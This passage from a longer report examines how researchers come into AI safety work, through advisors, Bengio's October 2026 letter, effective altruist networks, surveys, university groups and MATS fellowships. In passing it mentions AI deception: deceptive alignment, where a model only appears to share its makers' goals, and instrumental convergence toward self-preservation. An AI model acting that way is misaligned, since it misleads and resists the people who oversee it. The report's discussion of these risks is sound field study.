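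One of their adjustments, inverse probability weighting, is easiest to follow with invented numbers. Take 200 postdocs, half in applied topics and half in basic ones. Patenting advisers take on 80 of the applied group and 20 of the basic group. Suppose these shares of postdocs go on to patent:

| Topic | Adviser patents | Adviser does not patent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applied | 40% of 80 | 30% of 20 |
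| Basic | 15% of 20 | 5% of 80 |

Of the 100 postdocs with patenting advisers, 35 go on to patent, compared with 10 of the other 100. Much of this 25-point gap exists only because patenting advisers attract people in applied topics. The method weights each postdoc by one divided by the probability of having the kind of adviser they had. An applied postdoc with a patenting adviser had a probability of 0.8 and counts as 1.25 people, while a basic postdoc with one had a probability of 0.2 and counts as 5. After weighting, each kind of adviser has equal numbers of applied and basic postdocs. The shares who patent become 27.5% and 17.5%, a gap of 10 points.

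Weighting corrects only for what the researchers measured. If some postdocs already hoped to found a company and chose their advisers accordingly, and the data didn't capture this, the remaining 10 points would still overstate the adviser's effect. Liu and colleagues therefore also used an instrumental variable, something that affects which adviser a scientist gets but is otherwise unrelated to whether the scientist patents. A hypothetical example is whether a patenting adviser had a vacancy in the year the scientist was looking. They also drew on qualitative evidence. Across these methods, they found that young scientists adopted their advisers' orientation, and they interpret the effect as causal.

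Random assignment is a simpler way to settle the matching problem. In *Social Influence in Career Choice*, Eesley and Wang randomly assigned students in an entrepreneurship class a mentor who either was or was not an entrepreneur. Students with an entrepreneur as a mentor were more likely to take up entrepreneurial careers, particularly if their parents were not entrepreneurs. This suggests that a mentor in AI safety would matter most to students who know nobody else in the field, although a class mentor has far less power than a doctoral advisor.

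Both results make it plausible that advisors pass on more than technical skills, but the size of the effect could be quite different for safety work. A biologist can patent research they would have done anyway, and may earn money from it, whereas a machine learning student who takes up safety usually has to change the research itself. Safety work is also harder to count than patents, which are public records, because it is often debatable whether a paper qualifies.

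Because students partly choose their advisors, an advisor's influence is easiest to see in students who joined the group before the advisor moved. Students who came to Bengio in 2019 to work on deep learning could not have chosen him for a change he made in 2023. Their later topics would be good evidence of his influence if compared with those of similar students elsewhere. Suppose safety papers rose from 5% to 30% of the output of students whose advisors moved in 2023, and from 5% to 12% among students whose advisors did not. Both groups lived through the release of ChatGPT, so the extra 18 percentage points would be a rough estimate of the advisors' effect. The estimate would include students who changed topics only for the funding. It would also be too high if some advisors had moved because their students were already turning to safety.

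### Students who move first

Paul Christiano, Aaronson's former student, went into AI safety years before Aaronson did and influenced him by example, without having to persuade him directly.

A student can interest an advisor in AI safety even without an advisor's power to offer a salary or withhold a recommendation letter. The two may meet every week for years, and the student can do most of the initial work by reading the papers, picking a problem the advisor would find respectable, and running the first experiments. The advisor contributes some comments and becomes a co-author, learning more about the subject with little effort. If the paper does well, the advisor may suggest a second one to another student.

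A safety paper written jointly with a student is weak evidence that the advisor has switched to safety. Many advisors put their names on projects outside their main interests, and the group may drop the subject when the student leaves. It is stronger evidence if the advisor gives the topic to new students after the first one has graduated.

Joint papers also don't show who influenced whom. When an advisor and a student publish their first safety paper together, the advisor may have assigned the topic, or the student may have spent two years asking to work on it. Earlier evidence of the student's interest can help, such as a workshop paper written without the advisor or a fellowship won before joining the group. Published accounts probably understate students' influence, because senior researchers have little reason to publicize that a student persuaded them.

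### Students who choose an advisor for safety

Once an advisor is known for safety work, students who already want to do it will apply. Such people might now want to join Bengio's group, LawZero or Aaronson's programme in Austin. When they join, the advisor seems to have persuaded more people than he or she did.

In a hypothetical group of ten students, one works on safety when the group's advisor moves into the field. Over the next three years, four of the others graduate, and the advisor replaces them with students who applied because of the move. One of the remaining students switches to safety. Six of the ten now work on safety, but the advisor has changed at most one person's mind.

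The advisor may still have made a large difference to the four newcomers. Without a place in this group, one of them might have joined a capabilities group and drifted into its topics, and another might have left research. Others would have found a safety advisor elsewhere. The advisor's counterfactual effect depends on how scarce safety advisors are, so it comes more from offering places than from persuading students. It was probably larger in 2019, when few professors supervised safety theses, than it is now.

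In an established field, applicants choose among advisors whose interests they already know. Advisors who change direction are more informative to study because they have some students who came for the old subject and others who came for the new one. Aaronson's two doctoral students in alignment could be in either group, because he has said what they work on but not whether they came to him for quantum computing.

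### Bengio's letter to the researchers he trained

An advisor loses most of these means of influence when a student graduates. Bengio's letter of 8 October 2026 is therefore unusual, because he wrote to people whose careers no longer depended on him. He addressed it to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work", and the second group includes much of the deep learning field.

In his letter, Bengio argues that safety efforts at the leading companies are not slowing a dangerous race enough, because they sometimes conflict with the goal of shipping the next model. He rejects the argument that each company must win because the others would be worse, and does not expect governments to regulate in time. He therefore asks anyone who truly prioritises safety to leave. The letter came during a run of resignations that autumn, and he quotes Jacob Coxon, a much less well-known researcher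 who had quit, on how others stayed because they felt resigned to the race.

He acknowledges that the choice is hard. He grants that people inside the companies have more information and resources than the public, and says that he is not judging those who stay. The governments of Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work, and he tells his readers that it lacks time "and people like you". Readers thus get an argument, the example of someone who changed course late in a career, and a possible employer. The value of that job offer depends on LawZero's prospects, however, and critics doubt that its approach would be technically sound in practice. They also think it may arrive too late because the leading companies are advancing so fast.

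Many of the people the letter asks to leave already work on safety. Joining LawZero would be a switch to safety work for a former student who works on capabilities, but only a change of employer for someone on a company's alignment team. Any count of departures after the letter would have to separate these two groups and allow for people who were already planning to leave.

In the following weeks, people argued publicly more about the general advice to quit than about Bengio's letter. Scott Alexander, a writer with a large following in the rationalist community, attacked the advice, which he called SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander would like a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. Without one, Alexander argues, survival may depend on having people who take alignment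 seriously inside the leading companies, and those people are the most likely to act on a call to resign. Mowshowitz replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. He also thinks the two sides differ less in practice than they seem to.

Alexander's objection only partly applies to Bengio. Alexander describes SURA as having no plan if the race goes on, whereas Bengio has LawZero. But a safety researcher who believes their current team might catch a dangerous flaw in the next model still has a reason to stay. Bengio acknowledges that reason in his letter but doesn't say how to weigh it.

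Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, also took Bengio's side of the general question. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026), he writes that Scott Alexander has been one of his five greatest heroes since Buterin was a teenager, and that Alexander's early essays on morality became a cornerstone of his own philosophy. He argues that Alexander's present position is the exact opposite of those essays. Bengio's former students could likewise use what he taught them about judging evidence to reject his advice.

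## Effective altruist and rationalist contacts

Buterin had admired Scott Alexander's essays since his teens, long before the two disagreed about resigning from AI companies. Many people enter the effective altruist and rationalist networks this way, by reading a writer they have never met. Some later befriend other readers, then meet people who work on AI risk, some of whom help them find jobs. This influence usually starts earlier than a doctoral advisor's, before the person has a research field.

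### From a book to a job

*The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, published in March 2026 by Coefficient Giving grantmaker Asya Bergal, includes Marius Hobbhahn's story alongside those she collected from Adam, Catherine and Max. In his first week at university in 2015, someone handed Hobbhahn *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of machines smarter than people. He later took a master's degree and began a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for safety work. In 2022 a personal grant let him do safety research on the side. He says it left him "no excuse anymore", because he could stop worrying about money and a stable career. He then paused his doctorate to join MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with mentors in safety research. His mentor and other people he met in the San Francisco Bay Area encouraged him to found Apollo Research, which tests AI systems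 for deception.

Hobbhahn studied machine learning in order to work on AI safety, so he had chosen the field years before his apparent switch from machine learning research. He credits that choice partly to people he looked up to, who already took the problem seriously.

Ryan Kidd moved into AI safety from physics rather than machine learning. During his doctorate he helped run the effective altruism group at the University of Queensland, and Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* convinced him that AI was the most pressing risk to humanity. Two research organisations turned him down. In 2022 he flew from Australia to Icecone, a workshop on AI risk in Berkeley, where he met funders, researchers and several future colleagues. He now directs MATS.

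Bergal thinks events like Icecone work mainly by letting newcomers talk to professionals, ideally one to one. She also speculates that meeting people at a similar stage makes a career change feel like a real possibility to someone who had only read about AI risk online. The organisers' attention can also be persuasive. Aric Floyd, who now presents videos about AI, said the amount Icecone's organisers spent on each guest was a "costly signal" that it was worth his while to think about the subject. Such attention raises $F$, the researcher's estimate of their own fit in the rule from the first section, without adding any argument about AI.

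Career advice is another route into AI safety. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that grew out of effective altruism, publishes guides and offers free calls with an advisor. In 2025 it narrowed its focus to helping the transition to human-level AI go well, and made connecting people with jobs in the field a priority. It has also restarted its headhunting programme. Someone who calls for general advice on doing good is therefore now more likely to be introduced to a safety researcher.

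Introductions matter when applicants far outnumber places. MATS made about 120 offers to about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026. MATS (2026) analysed its own selection and found that references from people at AI safety organisations predicted admission better than any other type of reference. In earlier cohorts, these references only modestly predicted mentors' later ratings, and other parts of the application mostly explained this link. Mentors rate only the people they admit, which makes any predictor look weaker than it is. Still, a reference from inside the field seems to improve an applicant's chance of getting a place more than it helps predict their performance.

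### Neel Nanda's route from finance

Neel Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, listed his influences for Bergal. At 14 he read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's fan fiction, which led him to LessWrong and effective altruism. At 17 or 18 he attended ESPR, a summer programme run by people from the rationalist community, where he picked up ideas about ambition and clear thinking and made his first in-person connections. At Cambridge he made friends through the effective altruism group. He still expected to go into finance and considered AI safety "kind of weird and vague".

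In his second year he had a call with 80,000 Hours and came away thinking he had been too perfectionist. He did not need to be sure he wanted to work on AI safety for the rest of his life before trying it, and could start by gathering information. The advisor also put him in touch with people doing the work, including experiments at AI laboratories. He already knew some of them but hadn't got round to asking them about it, and the call gave him a reason to.

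Nanda graduated in 2020, when the pandemic made his planned master's degree unappealing. He nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street, then decided he was being too cautious and spent a year on three safety internships instead. He described the first, a theory internship at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, as "kind of useless" in terms of impact. The second, at DeepMind, made safety research feel like a career in which he could learn real skills. The third, at a Berkeley centre founded by Stuart Russell, was harder because he worked remotely across an eight-hour time difference. By the end he had talked to many people in the field and believed he had "realistic job options". Anthropic then offered him a job, and with Chris Olah as his mentor he found that interpretability suited him very well.

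Nanda had known about the AI safety arguments since his teens but was still heading for a career in finance. Later contacts mostly changed his view of what the work was like and whether he could do it. Without the pandemic, he might have spent the year on a master's degree and tried safety work later or not at all.

Nanda gave up a well-paid offer, but a robotics professor can't easily spend a year on three internships to find out whether safety research suits them.

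### The funder's surveys

Bergal says she chose her stories to illustrate successful outreach. Her team's two surveys cover many more people, but the funder also chose whom to invite.

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, surveyed 217 people. Most were involved in or interested in longtermist work, which aims to protect humanity's long-term future and includes work on AI risk. Staff and their advisors mainly invited people they knew and expected to have especially valuable careers. Open Philanthropy asked each person what, since their teens, had most increased the good they expected to do compared with their peers, and then to choose the four most important factors. This question is broader than why someone took up AI safety, and some people answered with their own altruism or a supportive family.

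Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* reports that organisations received roughly 40% of the credit, specific people 30%, books and other writings 15%, and groups and discussion forums 10%. These shares cover only about 38% of the 867 answers Open Philanthropy collected. The rest, such as "EA community", medical school or an open-minded temperament, didn't fit the four categories. Specific people therefore accounted for about 12% of all the answers, or roughly 100 of the 867.

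The distinction between people and organisations was also partly arbitrary. When a respondent credited coaching from 80,000 Hours, the analysts gave half the credit to the organisation and half to the coach, so credit for Nanda's call would have been split the same way.

The results also depended on whether people were given a list of influences. When they answered without prompts, local and student groups came first or tied for first with 80,000 Hours. When they rated a list of 34 influences, the groups came fourth or seventh, depending on the measure. The funder ranked first or second on the prompted measures and 13th or 15th on the unprompted ones. It knew who had written each answer, which probably helped its rating. In a sample of 50 people, about a fifth contradicted themselves by choosing something from the list over an influence they had earlier put among their top four.

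In 2023 Bergal's team ran a similar survey, asking 329 people to name their four most important influences without a list to choose from. The table gives some of the most common answers and a few less common ones for comparison.

| Influence named in 2023 | People | Share of 329 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
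| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

The 2023 figures are shares of people, each of whom could name four influences, whereas the 2020 figures are shares of credit. So the 25% for university groups in 2023 doesn't mean that they had become more important since 2020, when they received 10%.

A list of common answers also hides the influence of friends. If 80 people each credit a different friend, no friend makes the list, whereas 80 people crediting the same type of group would put it at the top. Adam said that being around smart people who planned careers in AI safety was probably necessary for him to consider one. He could have credited either Harvard's AI safety group or the friends he made there.

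Bergal warns that her team found respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that do this sort of outreach. Respondents knew that Coefficient Giving was asking, which may have made them think of programmes it paid for, and 60% named at least one that her team was funding. She also has a stake in the result, since her essay urges more people to take up the kind of work her team funds.

Both surveys are too old to show reliably what works now. The 2023 survey mainly captured effects from 2020 to 2022, and Rose thinks most of those in the 2020 survey happened between 2015 and 2018. Rose also calls the earlier data primarily "success stories". The survey could reach people the community had partly put off, but its invitation list would not have included anyone who had left entirely or had never wanted to join.

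The respondents in 2020 first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at an average age of 20, when most people don't yet have a research field to switch from.

### Personal contact in the 2024 EA Survey

The EA Survey, run by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, is larger and open to anyone in the community. In 2024, 45% of those who answered the question said personal contact with effective altruists had been important in getting them involved. The share was 60.9% among the highly engaged and 26.5% among everyone else. More people chose 80,000 Hours (59.2%, or 53.2% excluding those who came to the survey through it), but respondents could choose any number of options and picked 3.7 on average.

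The gap of 34 percentage points suggests that friends draw people further in, but it could also arise because people who are already keen go to more events and make more friends there. In the 2019 survey, 60.7% of the most engaged group had more than ten personal connections in the community, compared with under 2% of those with moderate engagement or less. The survey's examples of considerable engagement include attending an EA Global conference and organising a meetup. Both are good ways to make contacts, so some of the gap would appear even if friends had no effect on anyone's commitment.

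Researchers could better test whether friends increase people's involvement in effective altruism by surveying people about their contacts when they first hear of the movement and again two years later. If those who began with a friend in the movement became more involved than equally interested people who began with a podcast, the friend probably helped. The 2024 survey relied on people's memories, and by then the highly engaged had many more friends in the movement to remember.

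Even then, the outcome would be involvement in effective altruism rather than a change of research field. Many members came to the movement through an interest in global poverty, and 34.2% of respondents said that GiveWell, which recommends charities, had been important in getting them involved. A machine learning researcher can join a local group and give a tenth of their salary to malaria charities while still working on making image models more accurate. Conversely, Irpan moved to safety years after his effective altruism phase.

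Not all effective altruists put AI first. According to Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, the 2024 survey asked about cause preferences as a separate question and had results from roughly 1,850 people. In another survey, people active in a range of causes generally considered AI risk less promising than global health or animal welfare. Commenters on *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* debated how well that sample represented the movement. The survey's organisers replied that they had deliberately sought people who spent more than five hours a week on a particular cause, a much narrower group than the EA Survey covers. Even if the wider movement is keener on AI, the number of new members it attracts is a poor measure of how many researchers have moved into safety.

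To measure switching, surveyors would need to know what people worked on before and after they met the community. They could follow researchers who had published at a machine learning conference before their first effective altruism event, and compare them with similar researchers who never attended one. Even this comparison would not show whether people attended because they were already considering a move.

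### Newcomers who meet AI safety first

Bergal thinks that before 2023, many more of the people who now do important safety work got involved through effective altruism, and that newcomers now more often encounter AI safety "right away". Recent books and online essays about AI have wide audiences, and students can join an AI safety group without first taking an interest in other effective altruist causes, such as malaria prevention.

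Little data is available to check this. The 2023 survey came too early, and the EA Survey leaves out people who bypassed effective altruism. Application numbers give some support. In one year, MIT's AI safety programmes received about five times as many applications as its effective altruism programmes, after similar outreach. The AI safety programmes also attracted around two dozen olympiad winners and other top competitors, very few of whom took part in the effective altruism programmes. At Carnegie Mellon, AI safety and effective altruism events also drew largely different people. These are only two universities, both with many technical students, and students may simply prefer a subject that leads to a job.

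Transformer reports that applications to MATS grew about twentyfold in three years. The effective altruism movement is unlikely to have grown nearly as fast, so many of the new applicants probably came from outside the movement.

In a survey of AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. So at least 57% agreed without having heard of the term. The term is common in LessWrong discussions, so most of these people had probably spent little time there. However, the experts least familiar with such concepts were also the least concerned.

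People who bypass effective altruism can still depend on its donors. Bergal's team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, and its grantees include MATS, university groups and events for AI researchers. A student who knows little about the movement may therefore get a stipend, a desk and a mentor through its funding. If Bergal is right, effective altruism now has less influence through personal contacts and relatively more through funding.

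### The criticism that the network is closed

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) use the term "epistemic community" partly as a criticism. They examine the community's online forums and career advice, its forecasts about AI, its safety research, and its prize competitions. They argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A student might read a forecast on a forum, get career advice from people who accept it, and later do research that assumes the forecast is roughly right. The student could easily mistake these three encounters with the same assumption for three independent reasons to believe it.

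Transformer describes how close the personal ties can be. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, is married to a senior AI advisor at Coefficient Giving. Transformer itself gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving. The article's sources generally thought people handled such ties in good faith, but the article raises the concern that funders and researchers who live and work in the same few buildings may take their agreement as evidence that they are right.

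As a result, too many newcomers could choose the same topics. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. Researchers who study language processing have complained that eager trainees ignore mainstream academic venues and reinvent existing methods. This might particularly annoy established researchers considering a switch, because some of the reinvented methods could be their own.

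David Krueger asked safety researchers outside academia why they did not publish in the usual machine learning venues. Some said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Others said that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy and nobody wanted to. Researchers who don't already work with the first group may never see its work.

The network also draws heavily on a few universities. In the 2020 survey, the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for 40–55% of the impact that respondents credited to effective altruism groups. This share may be inflated because the funder invited people its advisors knew. In the 2024 EA Survey, men were more likely than women to say LessWrong had been important in getting them involved (23.7% compared with 11.3%), while women were more likely to cite personal contact (52.2% compared with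 43.3%). Recruiting through rationalist websites alone would therefore probably produce a more male field than recruiting through friends.

People in the network reply that closeness makes them faster. Hobbhahn told Transformer that even the quickest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Posts on forums such as LessWrong can get detailed comments within days, and anyone can read them for free. Trust also saves time in hiring, as Altair found when vetting applicants. Even by the article's account, academics often marry one another too, and a field that worked almost alone for nearly a decade was bound to become tight-knit.

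That history explains how the circle became small, but it is a weak reason to keep it small now that thousands of people want to join. Speed is a better reason, since a warning about a dangerous model may be useless after a year of peer review. But it is a weaker reason to keep outsiders from checking claims, since they could test a claim after it appears online without delaying its release.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked for independent checks in a pilot sample of ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim, although nine discussed their remaining risks or limitations. With only ten papers, the true share with independent checks could be as high as about 28%. Navaie coded the papers alone and did not code a matching sample of other machine learning papers, where such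 checks may also be rare. The pilot supports a call for more outside scrutiny but can't show that the community's closeness caused the lack of it.

According to a discussion under *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as technology, law and policy called the move into AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. They may have struggled because they lacked technical training as well as contacts. A machine learning professor would have the training but might know just as few people in AI safety.

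### Researchers put off by the association

The friends, forums and funders that draw some people to safety work can put others off. Krueger has written that some claims on LessWrong lead established academics to conclude that its users are at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know little and are very confident. A researcher with this impression may discount a sound argument because of where it appeared.

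People whom the network helped often had reservations about parts of it. In the 2020 survey, respondents reported negative feelings about rationalist organisations and writings more often than about the others, and more often said that these had hindered them. Respondents also rated some of them highly for the good they had done. Since the respondents were mostly people who had stayed, researchers outside the sample may well feel more negative.

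Other researchers object more to the movement's ideas than to its manners. *Whose Safety?* (2026) describes AI safety as a dynamic but insular community. It draws on an argument by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that connects the field's intellectual roots to a second wave of eugenics, through a family of ideologies that includes rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. A researcher whose closest colleagues find this argument convincing would lose their approval by moving to a safety organisation, so $A$ in the rule from the first section could be negative. This applies even if the researcher rejects the argument on the grounds that the history of an idea doesn't settle whether it is true, or that an engineer who tests models for dangerous abilities need not accept any of those ideologies.

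Money can also cause resentment. One expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) said that events meant to unite AI safety with AI ethics, which focuses on present harms such as discrimination, still leaned towards safety because "the safety groups have money and presence". Another participant thought researchers in the social sciences and human-computer interaction should approach safety communities instead of waiting for an invitation, though approaching them is easier for people who expect a welcome.

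In *Abstracted Away* (2026), three researchers describe feeling alienated from technical AI research in general, not from effective altruism in particular. They found one another, looked for mentors with similar experiences, and joined a group of critical technology scholars based at Stanford. One of them led a reading group there on Gebru and Torres's paper, and their conversations afterwards grew into *Abstracted Away*. Friends, mentors and shared reading influenced them much as they did Nanda, but drew them towards criticism of the AI field.

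Nobody has measured how many machine learning researchers have avoided safety work because of its association with effective altruism and rationalism. Bergal acknowledges that outreach can alienate potentially sympathetic people, but thinks the benefits have probably been much larger. Her surveys can't show whether she is right, because they cover only people who entered the field. Outreach may also put off different people from those it helps. For example, a university group might bring in ten students but put off a professor who could have supervised five of them.

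Organisers could estimate part of the effect by sending randomly chosen machine learning researchers the same invitation to a safety workshop, with half the letters naming an effective altruist funder and half naming a national science agency, and both funders paying for the event. If 6% accepted the first version and 9% the second, naming the effective altruist funder instead of the agency would have reduced acceptances by a third. The experiment would not measure how many guests later changed field.

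## Reading groups and mentored fellowships

In Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey, 25% of respondents named university groups. These groups often begin when a few students invite people they already know. The Harvard AI Safety Team started this way in spring 2022, after students spent a semester handing out *The Precipice* and holding dinners and discussions about existential risk. According to *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team*, the organisers individually emailed people they knew to be interested in AI safety, and nearly all joined.

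A reading group takes up about two hours of a newcomer's week. Members who want to do more can apply for a mentored fellowship, about three months of full-time research under an experienced safety researcher.

### Weekly meetings and retreats

The Harvard team met over dinner on Monday evenings. Members spent about half of each meeting silently reading the same text and then discussed it, so everyone had done the reading without needing homework. An organiser messaged most members before most meetings, especially those who seemed likely to skip. Safety researchers occasionally gave talks, which the organisers valued largely because newer members could see that safety researchers existed.

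After three months the team had more than 15 active members, nearly all of them seriously considering careers in AI safety. But it had admitted only people already considering a career in alignment, so this result is almost no evidence of whether the meetings changed anyone's mind.

That autumn the organisers and a sister group at MIT opened an introductory course to many more people. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* reports more than 230 applicants, about 130 people enrolled in 13 weekly groups, and about 60 still attending when the organisers wrote it. Those 60 included undergraduates, graduate students and postdocs. All but one of the discussion leaders had done research on their group's topic, so attending gave most participants a contact in AI safety.

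The fall from 130 to 60 could make the course look more persuasive than it was. Suppose 40 of the 130 already took AI risk seriously in the first week, and all 40 stayed. Their share of the group would rise from 31% to 67% without anyone changing their mind.

Some people may have left because of the syllabus. Many participants liked recent interpretability research best, but it came in weeks 7 and 8, after many others had left. The organisers had advertised alignment mainly as an interesting technical problem, and the early readings were less technical than the advertising suggested. Gates and Burns found that machine learning researchers also preferred technical material.

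The organisers recruited partly through friendships, asking students with many technically strong friends to message them directly. The possible reasons they gave for more people dropping out at MIT included a late start, the lack of an office and fewer groups of friends taking part together. Someone who keeps coming because of friends has more time to be persuaded by the arguments, but may also be there mainly for the company.

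The two groups held two retreats that term for a total of 85 people, including guests from Redwood Research, OpenAI and Anthropic. Several participants at each retreat said they were significantly more likely to pursue careers in alignment or related fields. The organisers did not report how many went on to do so.

### Adam Kaufman and Gabriel Wu

Adam Kaufman, who went from the Harvard group to Redwood Research, became more convinced that AI risk was urgent as language models kept improving, which he could have noticed without joining the group. He would presumably still have worried about AI without it, but in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* he guesses that he would have been "more depressed and confused about what I should do".

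He also thinks he probably wouldn't have his present job without a conversation he had in a hot tub at the retreat with Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood. He says his internship at Redwood, which he did through MATS, was necessary too. By then he needed a way into the field more than another argument about AI risk.

Gabriel Wu received a copy of *The Precipice* as a first-year student, before the Harvard team formally existed, and joined seven to ten people who met weekly in a dining hall to talk about existential risk. He then attended a long workshop in California and an interpretability bootcamp, interned at Redwood, and later became the team's director. Several people eventually convinced him to join OpenAI, where he works on alignment.

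Wu gives much of the credit to older students who picked him out and kept reminding him to apply for opportunities. He felt they believed in him, and thinks their attention made him much more likely to do the bootcamp and what followed. A reminder takes almost no effort to send and can matter a good deal to a student who doubts that applying is worth the trouble. However, the organisers deliberately introduced the most engaged and skilled participants to professionals, so the students who got the most help were also the most likely to find a safety job without it.

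Both men were students, so neither had an established research career to give up. The postdocs on the autumn 2022 course would tell us more about switching, but the organisers did not follow them separately.

### A diary from a 2026 retreat

In *Are we cooked?*, edwardf8 wrote down his views while flying to a Harvard and MIT retreat in March 2026 and again on the way home. Unlike people who describe a retreat years later, he did not yet know how his career would turn out. He was a Carnegie Mellon student who was already interested in AI safety, wanted an academic career and described himself as "very anti-company in general".

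After one evening with safety researchers, he wondered whether it was wrong to work at OpenAI with good intentions. The next day he talked with people from 10 a.m. until 5 a.m. One of them, Eric Gan of Redwood, taught him to be critical of the companies but not of the people in them. He flew home thinking there were real reasons to expect AI to automate research soon. He still wanted strong regulation and still planned to go to graduate school, though he now felt he had to answer the criticism that academic work would have too little impact.

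The retreat changed his opinion of the leading laboratories more than his plans. He was also among people there who approved of jobs at those laboratories and questioned academic ones, so such contact can affect where people do safety work as well as whether they do it. He felt alone for a couple of days afterwards, and found that others who had been to such workshops had felt the same.

### How MATS chooses fellows

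MATS mentors come from organisations such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Redwood. The winter 2027 programme offers a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 of computing, and free housing and food. Fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and more than 80% get one, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*.

The most detailed information about how MATS selects applicants comes from an unsigned analysis dated 10 May 2026. It was almost certainly written inside MATS, since whoever wrote it had applicants' records and mentors' confidential ratings, and gave advice on choosing the next cohort. One part, *C5 — Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, mentions that Sanyu rescored old applications, and MATS lists a Sanyu on its staff who runs the application process.

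The counts for summer 2026 come from MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*.

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the last stage, review by mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor or team | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

According to MATS's short description of the process, about 600 people reached the last stage. That figure probably refers to the largest track, experimental research, from which 638 people went on to the mentors.

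Most applicants fell at the second stage, where a language model graded their materials. On the experimental track it combined research skill ($R$), technical ability ($T$) and soft skills ($S$):

$$\text{score} = 0.50\,mR + 0.35\,T + 0.15\,S$$

The multiplier $m$ is 1 for research experience that directly matches the projects on offer, 0.85 for experience in a neighbouring area and 0.60 for distant experience. Someone with 3 on all three components would therefore score 3.0, about 2.8 or about 2.4. Applicants who reached the mentors on this track averaged about 2.5, so distant experience could lower an otherwise strong applicant's score to around the average. A researcher switching from another part of machine learning would probably lose some points this way, while someone who had already done safety research would lose none.

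MATS also asked applicants to rank the risks from AI and scored how closely each ranking matched a reference ordering. MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* describes this score and recommends keeping it as a low-effort, effective screen. A programme has good reason to prefer people who share its priorities, but selecting them leaves mentors with fewer participants whose views they could change.

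MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about 26% of applicants had applied before. Mentors ranked 15.2% of these returning applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. People who apply again after a rejection are already interested in AI safety without a fellowship.

MATS's acceptance rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, according to a comment quoted in *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. As MATS becomes more selective, its fellows' later success depends more on who they were before the program.

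### Marius Hobbhahn and Apollo Research

Marius Hobbhahn was already committed to AI safety when he paused his machine learning doctorate to join MATS in the winter of 2022–23. A grant had let him start safety research on the side, and its public record, *Marius Hobbhahn*, lists the amount as $30,103 over nine months.

MATS influenced how he acted on this commitment. During the fellowship he concluded that the biggest problem was deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its makers' goals, and that nobody was building tests for it. He had time to run experiments and work out a research plan, and he met people who became early members of Apollo Research.

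Hobbhahn says Apollo would not exist without MATS. He explains that founders need to know and trust one another, and that at MATS they could follow one another's research for weeks without committing to anything. This is more convincing than general gratitude because he describes how the fellowship made the difference. He might have met suitable colleagues elsewhere in Berkeley, but probably not as quickly or with as much chance to see how they worked.

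He and Wu have since become MATS mentors. A fellowship's alumni can therefore become contacts for later cohorts, so newcomers learn which problems matter from people who came through the same programme.

### What former fellows credit

In 2024, MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and received 72 responses (a 46% response rate). Mentorship was the most valuable part of MATS, or a significant part of its value, for 72% of respondents, and 82% said the same of their peers. These figures suggest that fellows learn from each other as well as from their mentors. They don't show that most fellows preferred their peers, because respondents could rate both highly. MATS found that the mentors who added least usually had little time or less experience of mentoring.

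Peers were also useful after the fellowship. Sixty-three percent of respondents had met a research collaborator through MATS. One said they probably would not have been as committed to a career in AI safety without the connections and sense of community. But another came away feeling out of place in the community and became less involved, though they wondered whether this was a useful thing to learn.

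The fellowships also affected some people who had never attended. One former fellow interested others at their university in alignment, and their advisor was about to offer a course on safety. Another said that leaving to do work unrelated to their doctorate had slightly damaged their relationship with their supervisor.

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. 32 people said the programme had improved their research or technical skill, 30 said it had strengthened their résumé, 24 said it had given them professional connections and 21 said it had given them a reference from their mentor. The analysis's summary ranks connections and résumés above skill, but its table puts skill first. Skill led résumés by only two people, so the order matters little.

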